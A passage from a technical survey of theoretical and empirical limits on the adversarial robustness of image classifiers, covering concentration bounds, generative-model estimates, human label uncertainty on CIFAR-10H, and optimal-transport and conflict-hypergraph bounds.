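| Generated MNIST | Published limit | | 98.2% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| Generated MNIST | Limit for overall error | | 98.4% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
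| ImageNet10 | Adv-Train | 82.1% | 67.8% | 47.1% | 23.4% |
| ImageNet10 | TRADES | 83.4% | 68.5% | 49.1% | 27.8% |
| ImageNet10 | Published limit | | 83.5% | 81.8% | 80.0% |
| ImageNet10 | Limit for overall error | | 84.8% | 84.6% | 84.3% |

At ε = 2, the best classifier on ImageNet10 is robust on 49.1% of images, while the published limit is 81.8%. At ε = 3, the gap widens to 52 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that either better training methods exist or something other than this limit makes robust classification hard.

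"Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models" concludes that earlier claims about the inevitability of adversarial examples don't apply to real image distributions. The limits alone can't support this, because an upper limit doesn't show that any classifier comes close to it. The published limit of 81.8% is only about three points below the 85% that follows from the clean error alone. We would see a limit this high if robust classifiers existed, but also if they didn't and the theorem were too weak to rule them out.

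### Attacks that stay on generated images

Zhang and colleagues restricted the adversary to images that the generator can produce. The in-distribution adversarial risk of a classifier is the probability that a generated image x of class i has a misclassified image g_i(z′) within distance ε. This risk can't exceed the ordinary adversarial risk, because the adversary has fewer images to choose from. The theorem's lower bound also applies to the in-distribution risk, since the proof uses only generated images.

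The restriction excludes almost every perturbation of an image, because the result is no longer an image BigGAN can generate. BigGAN has 120 latent variables, so its outputs for one class form a surface of at most 120 dimensions inside a 3,072-dimensional space.

In-distribution robustness (one minus this risk) gives a lower bound on intrinsic robustness. For any classifier f, we can define a second classifier that agrees with f on images the generator can produce and gives the true label everywhere else. The two have the same clean error, because the generator produces every image in the distribution. The second classifier errs only on images the generator can produce, so an unrestricted adversary does no better than one limited to those images. The second classifier's ordinary robustness therefore equals the in-distribution robustness of f. The argument requires images of different classes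 to be more than ε apart, because the definition of in-distribution risk lets the adversary use only images from x's own class. Nobody knows how to train this second classifier, or one with the error regions from earlier searches.

Measuring in-distribution robustness requires an attack in latent space. The adversary wants a z for which f mislabels g_i(z) and g_i(z) is within ε of x. PGD doesn't work here, because there is no simple way to pull z back when the image leaves the budget. Zhang and colleagues instead minimised a sum of two terms,

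‖g_i(z) − x‖ + λ · (adversarial loss),

where the adversarial loss is low when f mislabels the image. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a starting point. For ImageNet10 this was the latent vector that had produced x. For the digits, a separate optimisation found a z whose image was close to x.
2. Minimise the sum for up to 10,000 iterations, starting with λ = 1.
3. Lower λ if the result is a misclassified image, so that the next attempt stays closer to x. Otherwise raise it. Make five rounds of this search.
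4. Count a success only if the misclassified image is within ε of x.

They attacked each classifier at several stages of training. In-distribution robustness was much higher than ordinary robustness in every setting, and close to the theoretical limit on ImageNet10. They take this as a sign that trained classifiers are still far from the intrinsic limit.

A failed attack doesn't prove that x is safe. The search may have stopped at a local minimum, or the five values of λ may not have included a good one. Every misclassified image that the search misses makes the classifier appear more robust than it is. The measured figure is therefore an overestimate of a lower bound and could be above the true intrinsic robustness.

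The half-space search, which appeared a year later, would avoid this problem on the same data because it never undercounts the images at risk. A generator can also supply as many held-out images as are needed for the count.

### From generated images to real ones

Even an exact limit for generated images may not hold for photographs, and how much it changes depends on how closely the two distributions match. Suppose we could pair every real image with a generated one so that the two are within distance ρ of each other in all but a share t of the pairs. Consider any error region that contains at least a share α of the real images.

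1. Expanding the region by ρ covers at least a share α − t of the generated images.
2. Expanding it by a further ε covers at least h(α − t, ε) of them, where h is the concentration function of the generated images.
3. Expanding it by ρ once more covers at least h(α − t, ε) − t of the real images.

A limit computed for generated images at budget ε therefore becomes a slightly weaker limit for real images at budget ε + 2ρ. If ρ were 5, for example, the limit for ε = 2 would apply to real photographs only at a budget of 12. For a 32 × 32 photograph, a distance of 5 means a typical difference of about 23 brightness steps per value, which would look like a fairly good match. Fawzi and colleagues prove a similar result for the average perturbation needed to change a prediction, where they add the average distance between paired images to the limit.

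Zhang and colleagues did not estimate this distance. Their comparison of classifiers with the limits is fair because both concern the same generated images, but their conclusion about real image distributions also depends on how good the generators are.

### Bounds from the density of images

A different kind of limit depends on how tightly a class is packed, and does not require a smooth generator. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* proves one for images with pixel values from 0 to 1, which fill a cube of volume 1. Let U be the maximum probability density of a class, so that U = 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole cube. Suppose the classifier assigns this class to at most half of the cube. Then a random image of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

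1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

The proof bounds the probability of safe points, meaning points that the classifier assigns to the class and that are more than ε from any point with another label. By an isoperimetric inequality for the cube, their total volume is at most exp(−2πε²)/(2πε), so their probability is at most this bound times the maximum density.

For a perfectly spread-out class, the bound implies that at least 99.97% of images are vulnerable at ε = 1. But U can be very large. If each of the 3,072 values in a small photograph varied independently over only half of its range, U would be 2^3072, and the bound would be uninformative until ε reached about 18.4, which is a third of the cube's diagonal and far more than any budget in the experiments above.

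The density also explains why a limit need not become stricter as images get larger. The paper considers a "big MNIST" that replaces each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. Every ℓ2 distance grows by a factor of b, so an adversary needs exactly b times the budget to defeat all classifiers. The extra pixels add no new variation, and the increase in U cancels the effect of the higher dimension. Ordinary classifiers still became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which the paper attributes to weak training. The paper also found CIFAR-10 photographs much more vulnerable than 56 × 56 digits, which have about the same number of values per image, with or without adversarial training. It attributes at least part of this difference to a lower U for photographs, whose neighbouring pixels are less strongly correlated, but it does not measure U for either dataset.

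A generator could in principle supply that measurement. Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, showed how to compute densities from a GAN. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the image g(z) with respect to z. If no two latent vectors produce the same image, the density at x = g(z) is

P(x) = P(z) / √det(JᵀJ),

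where P(z) is the Gaussian density of z. The square root is the factor by which the generator stretches small volumes around z. Zhang and colleagues' Lipschitz constant depends only on the direction that stretches most, while this factor multiplies the stretching in all directions. To estimate densities for images that did not come from the GAN, Krusinga and colleagues trained a second network on generated images and their computed densities.

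Mahloujifar and colleagues credit this work with estimating an upper bound on the density and using it to prove concentration inequalities. The paper gives the density estimates but does not prove concentration inequalities from them, and there are two obstacles to applying the theorem for the cube to its estimates.

The densities are per unit of area on the generator's surface, while U is per unit of volume in the whole cube. A 100-dimensional surface has no volume in a 3,072-dimensional space, so U is infinite for a GAN's output and the theorem gives no limit. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* proposes thickening the surface by adding a little random noise to each pixel, which makes U finite. The limit then depends on the amount of noise.

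The other obstacle is that the density can be highest where there are few images. Krusinga and colleagues found that the MNIST digits with the highest density were all 1s, because 1s are so alike. This remained true when they removed every 1 from the training data. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 even assigned higher densities to MNIST digits than to most CIFAR-10 photographs. They explain that these plain images lie in a region with very high density but so little volume that it contains almost none of the probability. Such a region can make U so large that the bound becomes useless. One remedy would be to leave out the densest 1% of images, use the maximum density of the rest, and lower the guaranteed share of vulnerable images by one percentage point.

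### Flows and diffusion models

Zhang and colleagues' theorem applies to GANs and to any other generator that turns Gaussian vectors into images and has a known Lipschitz constant. A normalizing flow, for example, is an invertible network whose latent vectors have as many numbers as the images. Its outputs can therefore fill the whole image space instead of only a lower-dimensional surface, and its densities are per unit of volume. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) uses flows to compute a different limit, the lowest error that any classifier could have on unperturbed images from the modelled distribution.

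Other researchers have turned generative models into classifiers, usually by picking the label under which the model finds the image most probable. Such classifiers can provide evidence for a lower bound on intrinsic robustness, but a good fit to the data doesn't guarantee that they are robust. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) constructs a model that is almost identical to the data distribution in KL divergence, but which an adversary can fool on nearly half of all inputs. The model is wrong only inside a ball of very low probability, and almost half of the data lie in a thin shell around that ball. In experiments with flows, an attack designed to both fool the classifier and evade detection failed on every MNIST image but succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image.

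Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, have given better results. A diffusion classifier adds noise to an image and picks the label that best helps the model predict that noise. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) reports 100% robust accuracy for a theoretically optimal diffusion classifier, meaning one that perfectly fits the training and test images together. The trained version scored lower. The optimal model has in effect memorised the test images, so a slightly altered test image is still closest to its own original. The 100% figure is therefore weak evidence about new photographs.

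*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) proves a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the diffusion classifier. The bound limits how fast the classifier's scores can change with the input, so if the correct label's score is far enough above the others, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction. This guarantee doesn't depend on an attack failing, so it gives a sounder lower bound than the latent-space search.

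## Adding labels: limits for classifiers that err on ambiguous images

If someone shuffled all the labels in CIFAR-10, the half-space search would still return the same set and the same limit on robustness, because it uses only the images. It would do so even though the labels could no longer be predicted from the images. Zhang and Evans raise this objection to every estimate based on the concentration function h(α, ε).

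They also object that the limit allows for error regions that no training method would produce, so it may be far above the robustness that any learned classifier could reach.

### Two Gaussian clusters

Zhang and Evans's example has two equally common classes, each a spherical Gaussian. A point's true label depends only on which centre is nearer. They prove that, under ℓ2 distance, the set that grows least is a half-space beyond one centre, on the side away from the other class.

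The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to each cloud separately. As with the class-by-class generators, the best arrangement puts as much of the error as possible into one cloud. The half-space on the far side is at least as one-sided as any other set of the same probability.

A classifier with this error region would mislabel the points farthest from the class boundary, which have only points of their own class around them. Even copying the label of the nearest training example would get them right. Real classifiers tend to err near the boundary instead.

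How much this matters depends on the distance between the clouds. Suppose each cloud has standard deviation 1, the clean error is 5% and the budget is 1. The table compares the best half-space with the strip of errors that a classifier makes beside the true boundary when its own boundary is slightly misplaced.

| Distance between centres | Half-space after expansion | Strip after expansion |
|---|---|---|
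| 2 | 20.0% | 52.3% |
| 6 | 19.5% | 20.6% |

When the centres are close together, many points lie near the boundary, and the concentration function makes the task look far easier than it is for an ordinary classifier. Its estimate is only about one percentage point too optimistic when the centres are far apart.

### Scoring the ambiguity of an image

Photographs have no known boundary to measure from, so Zhang and Evans use disagreement between people instead. The label uncertainty of an image is

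1 − (share of people who choose the assigned label) + (share who choose the most popular other label).

Suppose the assigned label is cat, and 60% of people say cat and 35% say dog. The score is 1 − 0.60 + 0.35 = 0.75. If the assigned label were dog, the score would be 1 − 0.35 + 0.60 = 1.25. An image scores 0 if everyone agrees with its label, 1 if the most popular other label ties with it, and 2 if everyone chooses the same other label.

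A score above 1 suggests that the dataset's label is wrong. A classifier that agrees with most people on such an image counts as making an error, so some of the "errors" in this analysis are mistakes in the dataset.

The scores come from CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 judgments from 2,571 online workers, an average of 51 per image. They used obvious images as attention checks and excluded the 14 workers who scored below 75% on them.

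With 51 judgments, one wrong label raises an image's score by 2/51, or about 0.04, even if it was a misclick. The scores of truly ambiguous images are less precise. For the image that 60% call a cat and 35% a dog, the standard error is about 0.13.

Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people disagree. They note that people make so few errors on sharp pictures of clearly distinct objects that a small number of judgments provides little information. Ambiguity may therefore matter less for larger photographs, at least where the classes don't overlap.

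### What trained classifiers get wrong

Zhang and Evans then checked whether classifiers err on ambiguous images. They trained five networks, from a four-layer one to a large WideResNet, and every five epochs measured the average label uncertainty of the images each network misclassified. They did the same every ten epochs for adversarially trained networks, and compared the results with random sets of test images.

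As the networks became more accurate, the images they still misclassified were more ambiguous. For the leading models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, the misclassified images had an average label uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23. Across all test images, the average was below 0.1, as were more than 80% of the individual scores.

The images these models get wrong are about twice as ambiguous as the average image, but their average label uncertainty of 0.17 to 0.23 is still low. Uncertainty would be in that range if four to six of the 51 people chose the same wrong label for every image. Most people therefore label the typical misclassified image correctly. If the overall average is 0.09, and a model has 8% clean error with an average uncertainty of 0.17 on its errors, those errors account for only about 15% of the total label uncertainty. The other 85% comes from images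 that the model labels correctly.

### The constrained limit

The new estimate restricts the error regions under consideration. Let LU(E) be the average label uncertainty of the images in a set E. The problem becomes:

minimise μ(E_ε) over all sets E, subject to μ(E) ≥ α and LU(E) ≥ γ.

With γ = 0, this is the original problem. One minus the minimum is the intrinsic robustness of classifiers that have clean error at least α and whose errors have average uncertainty at least γ. The proof is the same as for the original identity, since any set that meets both conditions is the error region of some classifier. Adding the uncertainty condition can only remove sets from the minimization, so the intrinsic robustness limit can't rise.

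To estimate the minimum from a sample, one also has to estimate LU(E). Let δ be the largest sampling error in the share of images in any set under consideration. Let δ_η be the total error in an image's label shares, averaged over all images. For sets of probability at least α, Zhang and Evans bound the error in the estimate of LU(E) by

(4δ + δ_η)/(α − δ).

The published proof has a gap, because it assumes that the sampling error in a set's average uncertainty is at most twice the error in its share of the images. The set of all images is a counterexample, since its share is 100% in every sample but its average uncertainty varies between samples. The bound holds if δ also covers the part of each set with uncertainty above any given level, which makes the family of sets only slightly more complex.

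The bound is too loose to use at realistic sample sizes. With α = 5%, perfect human labels and a sampling error of one percentage point, it allows an error of 0.04/0.04 = 1 in a quantity that is compared with a threshold of about 0.17.

As the sample and the set family grow together, under the earlier conditions plus continuity in γ, the sampling error δ vanishes but the labelling error δ_η does not. Zhang and Evans prove that the estimate converges to a value between the true minimums for thresholds γ − δ_η/α and γ + δ_η/α. At α = 5%, an average labelling error of 0.01 per image shifts the threshold by up to 0.2, which is more than γ itself. If 90% of people call an image a cat and 10% call it a dog, asking 51 people typically produces an error of about 0.07 for that image.

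This is a worst case, in which all the labelling errors fall inside the error region and push its average the same way. Random errors in the votes would partly cancel out, but a consistent bias in how people label would remain however many images one collected.

### The search and its results

Zhang and Evans added one rule to the greedy search with balls or hypercubes. At each step, the search discards any candidate whose newly covered images have an average uncertainty below γ.

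This rule is stricter than the stated problem, which sets a minimum only for the region as a whole. Two balls of equal size with averages of 0.30 and 0.10 would together meet a threshold of 0.17, but the search excludes the second ball.

They split the 10,000 test images in half, using one half to search for a region and the other to measure it. They set γ to 0.17, the low end of the range for leading models. The table shows the robustness estimates on the held-out half for α = 5%, averaged over five trials.

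| Norm | ε | No label condition | γ = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| ℓ2 | 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| ℓ2 | 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the label condition lowers the estimate by only 1.4 points, and the standard deviation between trials was 1.0. At a higher clean error of 8% and the same budget, the estimate falls further, from about 90% to about 82%. The best model in the comparison had about 8% clean error and 66% robust accuracy, so the gap between its robust accuracy and the estimate shrinks from about 24 points to 16.

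### How far to trust the 82%

The search that produced the 82% figure may have missed a better region, so the true limit lies somewhere between 82% and the 92% that follows from the clean error alone. This assumes that the region it found also meets the ambiguity condition on new images. Zhang and Evans describe 82% as the most robustness one can hope for at this error rate, which does not allow for a better region.

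The search probably misses better regions. At 16/255 with no label condition, it gives 87.9%, while the half-space search gives about 92.7%. This gap of almost five points is larger than the four-point drop from adding the label condition.

A rough calculation suggests that better regions also exist under the label condition. Suppose a half-space holds 10% of the images, and the error region is the more ambiguous half of them. This region holds 5% of the images, and its expansion can't reach beyond the expanded half-space. If the images in the half-space average 0.09 and the clearer half of them average 0.01, the other half average 0.17, which is enough to meet the label condition. Extrapolating from Prescott and colleagues' results with a normal distribution suggests that the half-space would grow from 10% to about 13.5% at 16/255. That would make robustness of 86.5% possible, compared with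 the 83.8% from the search. At 8/255 the same construction gives about 88%, which is below the 91% in the table.

The estimate may also be too high, because a region that averages 0.17 label uncertainty on the training images may fall below that on new images and so fail the condition. A region containing 5% of the 5,000 training images has only about 250 of them, and one of its ten hypercubes may contain only 25. Some groups of 25 images will average 0.17 by chance. Zhang and Evans report the region's size on the held-out images but not its label uncertainty there.

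Zhang and Evans took γ = 0.17 from existing classifiers, so their limit applies to classifiers with similar errors. It would not apply to a new method whose errors were less ambiguous on average. The limit is useful for estimating how much more robust current classifiers could become if they kept misclassifying the same kind of image, but it depends on those classifiers as well as on CIFAR-10.

These problems weaken the conclusions drawn from the lower estimate. Zhang's blog post about the work, *ICLR 2022*, suggests that uncertain inputs may be a more fundamental reason than concentration for the vulnerability of robustly trained models. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, takes the result to imply less room for improvement than researchers had assumed. But at 8% clean error, the label condition can lower the true limit by at most about ten points, from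 92% to 82%, and possibly by much less. Even if the limit is 82%, the 16-point gap between it and the best model's 66% remains unexplained.

### Using the method without human labels

Few datasets have 51 human judgments per image, so Zhang and Evans tried to replace them with confident learning, which uses a trained classifier's predicted probabilities to find images that are probably mislabelled. It was a poor substitute, because over 30% of the images it flagged had a label uncertainty of exactly 0, meaning every person had agreed with the assigned label. Fewer than a quarter of the flagged images had a label uncertainty above 0.5, however many images they flagged.

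The classifier's uncertainty is therefore a poor proxy for where people disagree about labels. Until someone finds a better one, applying the method to a dataset such as ImageNet would require collecting many human labels for each image.

### Refusing to label ambiguous images

If classifiers do worst on ambiguous images, they might do better by declining to label them. Zhang and Evans tested this on an adversarially trained classifier from Carmon and colleagues, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Removing the 2% of test images with a label uncertainty above 0.7 raised clean accuracy from 89.7% to 90.3% and robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%. Removing any 2% of the images could have raised robust accuracy to at most 60.7%, so the actual gain was about three quarters of the maximum.

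Based on these percentages, the classifier got about 120 of the roughly 200 removed images right without an attack, but only about 30 under attack. Ambiguous images are therefore very easy to attack.

The classifier failed under attack on about 4,050 of the 10,000 test images, and only about 170 of those were among the removed images. The other 96% of these failures were on images with scores of 0.7 or less.

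A deployed classifier would have no human scores, so it would have to judge from the image it receives, which an adversary may already have altered. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested how well adversarially trained classifiers can do this. A classifier that abstains needs to be more uncertain about its wrong answers than about its right ones. Several training methods improved robust accuracy but made classifiers worse at ranking their answers this way, so they were too confident in some wrong answers to have abstained.

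Sournac and colleagues propose a training method that addresses this. Their network outputs an amount of evidence for each class and abstains when the resulting probabilities are too evenly spread. Training uses an attack to search for the perturbation that changes the evidence most, then penalises that change. On CIFAR-10, the method gave a better combination of robustness and uncertainty ranking than earlier methods. It still relies on the network's own uncertainty, which may differ from human disagreement as much as it did in the confident-learning test.

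### Ambiguity that the attack creates

CIFAR-10H measures how people see the original images, but an attack can also make a clear image ambiguous. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best CIFAR-10 classifier at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and collected the 2,629 altered images that it got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled them. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid.

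That is about 7% of the whole test set, whereas only about 2% of the unaltered images have a label uncertainty above 0.7. The two percentages use different criteria, so they aren't directly comparable, but the raters were also 25 percentage points more accurate on the unaltered versions, so the attack produced much of the ambiguity. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same wrong choice as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive because they appear to show an object of the wrong class.

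If people would correctly label every altered image that the network got right, their average accuracy over the full set would be 90.46%. This estimate comes from three raters, all researchers on the project. The attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further.

The result qualifies the earlier assumption that a budget of 8/255 leaves true labels unchanged. If an attack turns a horse into something that most people call a dog, the answer "dog" is scored as wrong on the benchmark but may be correct under the error-region definition. When Bartoldson and colleagues excluded the invalid images, their classifier's robust accuracy rose from 73.7% to 79.5%.

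### Class volume and overlap

Other researchers have used the classes without asking people about individual images. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data lie mostly in regions of very small volume. It calls such data "concentrated", but this property differs from a high h(α, ε), because data can occupy a tiny volume and still have error regions that grow slowly.

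Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this condition by fitting a box around each class in three image datasets, with sides along the class's principal components. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the average class's box had about the same volume as a cube with sides of 0.45. At 96 × 96 pixels, the equivalent side was about 0.05. These volumes are rough estimates because, to fit the boxes, they had to create at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating and otherwise altering at least a few hundred originals.

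The small volumes satisfy a necessary condition for robustness, but robust classification also requires the classes to be far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this generally intractable to check for real image distributions. One can still calculate how much error results from any overlap between classes, as *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) does for classifiers with guaranteed robustness.

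## Limits computed from overlap between classes

Suppose a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog are at most 2ε apart. The image halfway between them is within ε of both, so an adversary can turn either photograph into it. A classifier gives the halfway image only one label, which must be wrong for at least one of the photographs. Therefore, no classifier can be robust on both.

Counting such conflicts gives a lower bound on adversarial error without a risk threshold α. The bound does not need to exclude perfect classifiers because, under the corrupted-instance definition of a successful attack that it uses, even a perfect classifier can have a large adversarial risk.

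If no perturbation within the budget changes an image's true label, a classifier that always gives the true label resists every attack, so the lowest possible error is zero. A positive limit therefore means that some images have no single correct label, or that the budget is large enough to change the true label of some images.

### Two classes as a matching problem

Take a dataset of four cats and four dogs in which the following pairs are at most 2ε apart:

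- cat 1 and dog 1
- cat 1 and dog 2
- cat 2 and dog 2
- cat 3 and dog 2

All four of these conflicts involve cat 1 or dog 2, so a classifier can limit its adversarial errors to those two images and be robust on the other six. Two errors is also the minimum, because cat 1 conflicts with dog 1 and cat 2 conflicts with dog 2, and these pairs share no image, so each forces a separate error. The lowest possible adversarial error is therefore two in eight, or 25%.

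A matching is a set of conflicting pairs in which no image appears twice. For two classes, the number of pairs in the largest matching equals the smallest number of images a classifier must give up, by the König–Egerváry theorem. Standard algorithms find the largest matching exactly for thousands of images, whereas the searches for slow-growing sets are not guaranteed to find the optimum.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved the corresponding result for arbitrary distributions. Optimal transport is the study of the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another. Here, moving probability from an image of one class to an image of the other is free if the two are at most 2ε apart. Otherwise it costs one unit per unit of probability. If C is the lowest total cost and the classes are equally common, then

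least adversarial error = (1 − C)/2.

In the example, moving a cat to a dog counts as 0 for two of the four cats and 1 for the other two. C is therefore 2/4, and the formula gives 25% again.

A shorter proof by Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, brings back the ε-expansion. Let p₀ and p₁ be the distributions of the two classes. By a result called Strassen's theorem, C is the largest value of

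p₁(A) − p₀(A_2ε)

over all closed sets A. The class-1 probability inside A can move for free only to points in the expansion A_2ε. If class 0 has less probability there, the excess has to pay. In the concentration function, a single distribution determines the probability of both the set and its expansion. Here the two probabilities come from different classes, which is how the labels affect the limit.

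Bhagoji and colleagues derived the exact least error for two spherical Gaussian classes with standard deviation 1 and centres a distance d apart. Against an ℓ2 adversary with budget ε, it is Φ(ε − d/2) for any ε up to d/2. The adversary's best strategy is to shift each class by ε towards the other, and the best classifier has a flat boundary halfway between the centres. With centres 6 apart and a budget of 1, the least error is Φ(−2), or 2.3%, compared with 0.13% without an adversary. With centres 2 apart and the same budget, it is 50%, because the adversary can shift the two classes exactly onto each other.

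### Results for pairs of classes

For their experiments, Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, numbered 3 and 7 in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In MNIST these are the digits 3 and 7, and in CIFAR-10 they are cats and horses. The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute all four million ℓ2 distances between an image of one class and an image of the other.
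2. Give each pair a cost of 0 if its distance is at most 2ε, and 1 otherwise.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of the two classes with the lowest total cost. Divide this cost by 2,000 to get C.

Adversarially trained networks, attacked with PGD on the same images, had more error than the optimum. Because the images were the same, poor generalisation to new ones can't explain the gap. The gap widened as the budget grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. Training no longer converged at budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. PGD can miss adversarial examples, so the real gap may be larger.

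On MNIST the network had 99.9% clean accuracy. A limit based on concentration depends on the classifier's clean error, so it is very weak for a classifier this accurate. The matching limit still becomes positive once the perturbation budget is large enough to turn a three and a seven into the same image.

Bhagoji and colleagues suspected that training broke down because so many attacked images were close to the boundary between the classes. Later calculations for all ten CIFAR-10 classes show that class overlap doesn't make the task impossible at the point where training failed.

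### Many classes and the conflict hypergraph

With more than two classes, conflicts between pairs of images don't fully describe the overlap. If three images from three different classes are all the same ℓ2 distance apart, each pair conflicts when that distance is at most 2ε, but all three can be altered into the same image only when it is at most about 1.73ε. Between these two distances, every pair conflicts but no single altered image could have come from all three.

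Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, represent these cases with a conflict hypergraph. Its vertices are the images, and a hyperedge joins any set of images from different classes if their ε-neighbourhoods all share a point. They also allow soft classifiers, which give each class a probability and draw their answer at random from those probabilities.

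Let q_v be the probability that the classifier labels image v correctly under the worst attack. The best classifier solves a linear program:

maximise the average of q_v, subject to q_v ≥ 0 and, for every hyperedge, a total of at most 1.

The limit of 1 is necessary because all the images in a hyperedge can become the same altered image, and the classifier's probabilities for that image add up to 1. The constraints are also sufficient. For any values of q_v that satisfy them, a classifier can give each class, at each point, a probability equal to the largest q_v among that class's images within ε of the point. The images with these largest values form a hyperedge, so the probabilities add up to at most 1, and any remainder can go to any class.

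For the three images above, the program gives each a q_v of one half when they conflict only in pairs, so the least error is 50%. If all three neighbourhoods share a point, the values must add up to at most 1 and the least error is 67%. A classifier that doesn't randomise gets only one of the three right in either case. The first case can't occur in ℓ∞, where the neighbourhoods are axis-aligned boxes, because boxes that overlap in pairs always share a common point.

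The full program is too large to solve for real datasets. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, so about 10³⁷ sets of images could be hyperedges. Dai and colleagues therefore calculated lower and upper bounds on the optimum.

Keeping only hyperedges with at most two, three or four images gives a lower bound on the error, because dropping constraints can only lower the optimal error computed. Dropping the larger hyperedges has the same effect as giving the classifier a short list of classes that includes the right one. Another lower bound, which combines the optimal errors for all 45 pairs of classes, takes less computation but was much looser.

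An upper bound comes from finding a large set of images with no conflicts, since some classifier is robust on all of them. Finding the largest such set is NP-hard, but the Caro–Wei theorem guarantees a reasonably large one. Suppose the images are put in random order, and each is kept only if it comes before every image it conflicts with. An image with d conflicts is then kept with probability 1/(d + 1), and no two kept images conflict. Dai and colleagues used a weighted version of this argument.

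On the full training sets, the lower and upper bounds were nearly equal at small ℓ2 budgets. The upper bound did not rise sharply until the budget reached 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 3, CIFAR-10 had about 3 million hyperedges of three images and 10 million of four, but including them didn't change the lower bound. This may be because a few images conflict with many others, as cat 1 and dog 2 did, so giving up those few images would remove most of the hyperedges.

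The optimal error for ten-class CIFAR-10 was zero at budgets of 1 and 2, where the best certified models had errors of 60% and 80%. A classifier could therefore be perfectly robust on the training set's cats and horses at a budget of 1.5, beyond which Bhagoji and colleagues' training failed.

In a smaller test, Dai and colleagues used 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships. Training with TRADES could not get the error much below 60% at a budget where the optimal error was near zero. Random guessing would give 67%. Larger networks helped only slightly, and only at small budgets. The cause may be the set of functions the networks can represent or how training searches among them, but it isn't overlap between the training images.

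### Why a sample understates the overlap

These optima are exact for the sampled images, but they are biased downward as estimates for the distribution of all images. Let f be the best classifier for the whole distribution and L its adversarial error. The adversarial error of f on a random sample is L on average. The best classifier for that particular sample does at least as well as f, and often better, so the average sample optimum is at most L.

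The average cannot fall as the sample grows, because the best classifier for a large sample can also be applied to every smaller sample within it. The matching method therefore gives a lower bound on adversarial error that tends to be too low, and a limit on robust accuracy that tends to be too high. This underestimate of adversarial error is in the safe direction, but it can be as large as the adversarial error being estimated.

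Suppose two Gaussian classes in 3,072 dimensions have standard deviation 1 and centres that differ by 0.06 in every coordinate. The centres are 3.3 apart in Euclidean distance, so the best classifier has a clean error of only 4.8%. An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.03 can make the classes coincide by shifting each one halfway towards the other, so no classifier can have an error below 50% against it.

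The matching method would estimate zero for this problem. Two sampled points from different classes typically differ by about 5 in at least one coordinate, but they conflict only if they differ by at most 0.06 in all 3,072 coordinates, so no sample of practical size would contain a conflict. The estimate eventually becomes accurate with more data, but Pydi and Jog leave open how quickly the sample value of C approaches the true one.

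The same bias complicates comparisons between datasets. Bhagoji and colleagues found that reducing accuracy to chance took a much larger ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, and concluded that CIFAR-10's classes are better separated. But photographs vary more than digits, so any two sampled photographs are likely to be far apart whether or not their classes overlap.

Pydi and Jog tried to get a more informative limit by replacing each image with a Gaussian cloud centred on it. They used CIFAR-10 classes 3 and 5, which are cats and dogs. They found the best matching between the original images of the two classes, then applied the exact Gaussian formula to the two clouds in each matched pair. This transports the first noisy class into the second, though perhaps not optimally, so it gives a valid lower bound on the error for noisy images. At an ℓ2 budget of 3, the bound was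 25%, compared with zero without the noise.

The 25% figure depends on a very large amount of noise. Pydi and Jog set the noise's standard deviation σ to half the mean distance between images of the two classes. If every matched pair were at that mean distance, the bound would be Φ(ε/σ − 1), which is 16% without an adversary (ε = 0). For the bound to reach 25% at ε = 3, σ would have to be about 9 for every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, which would make any photograph unrecognizable. Pydi and Jog describe the bound as a limit for algorithms that train on noisy copies of the images, but it applies only if the test images are equally noisy.

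### Distances between classes in ℓ∞

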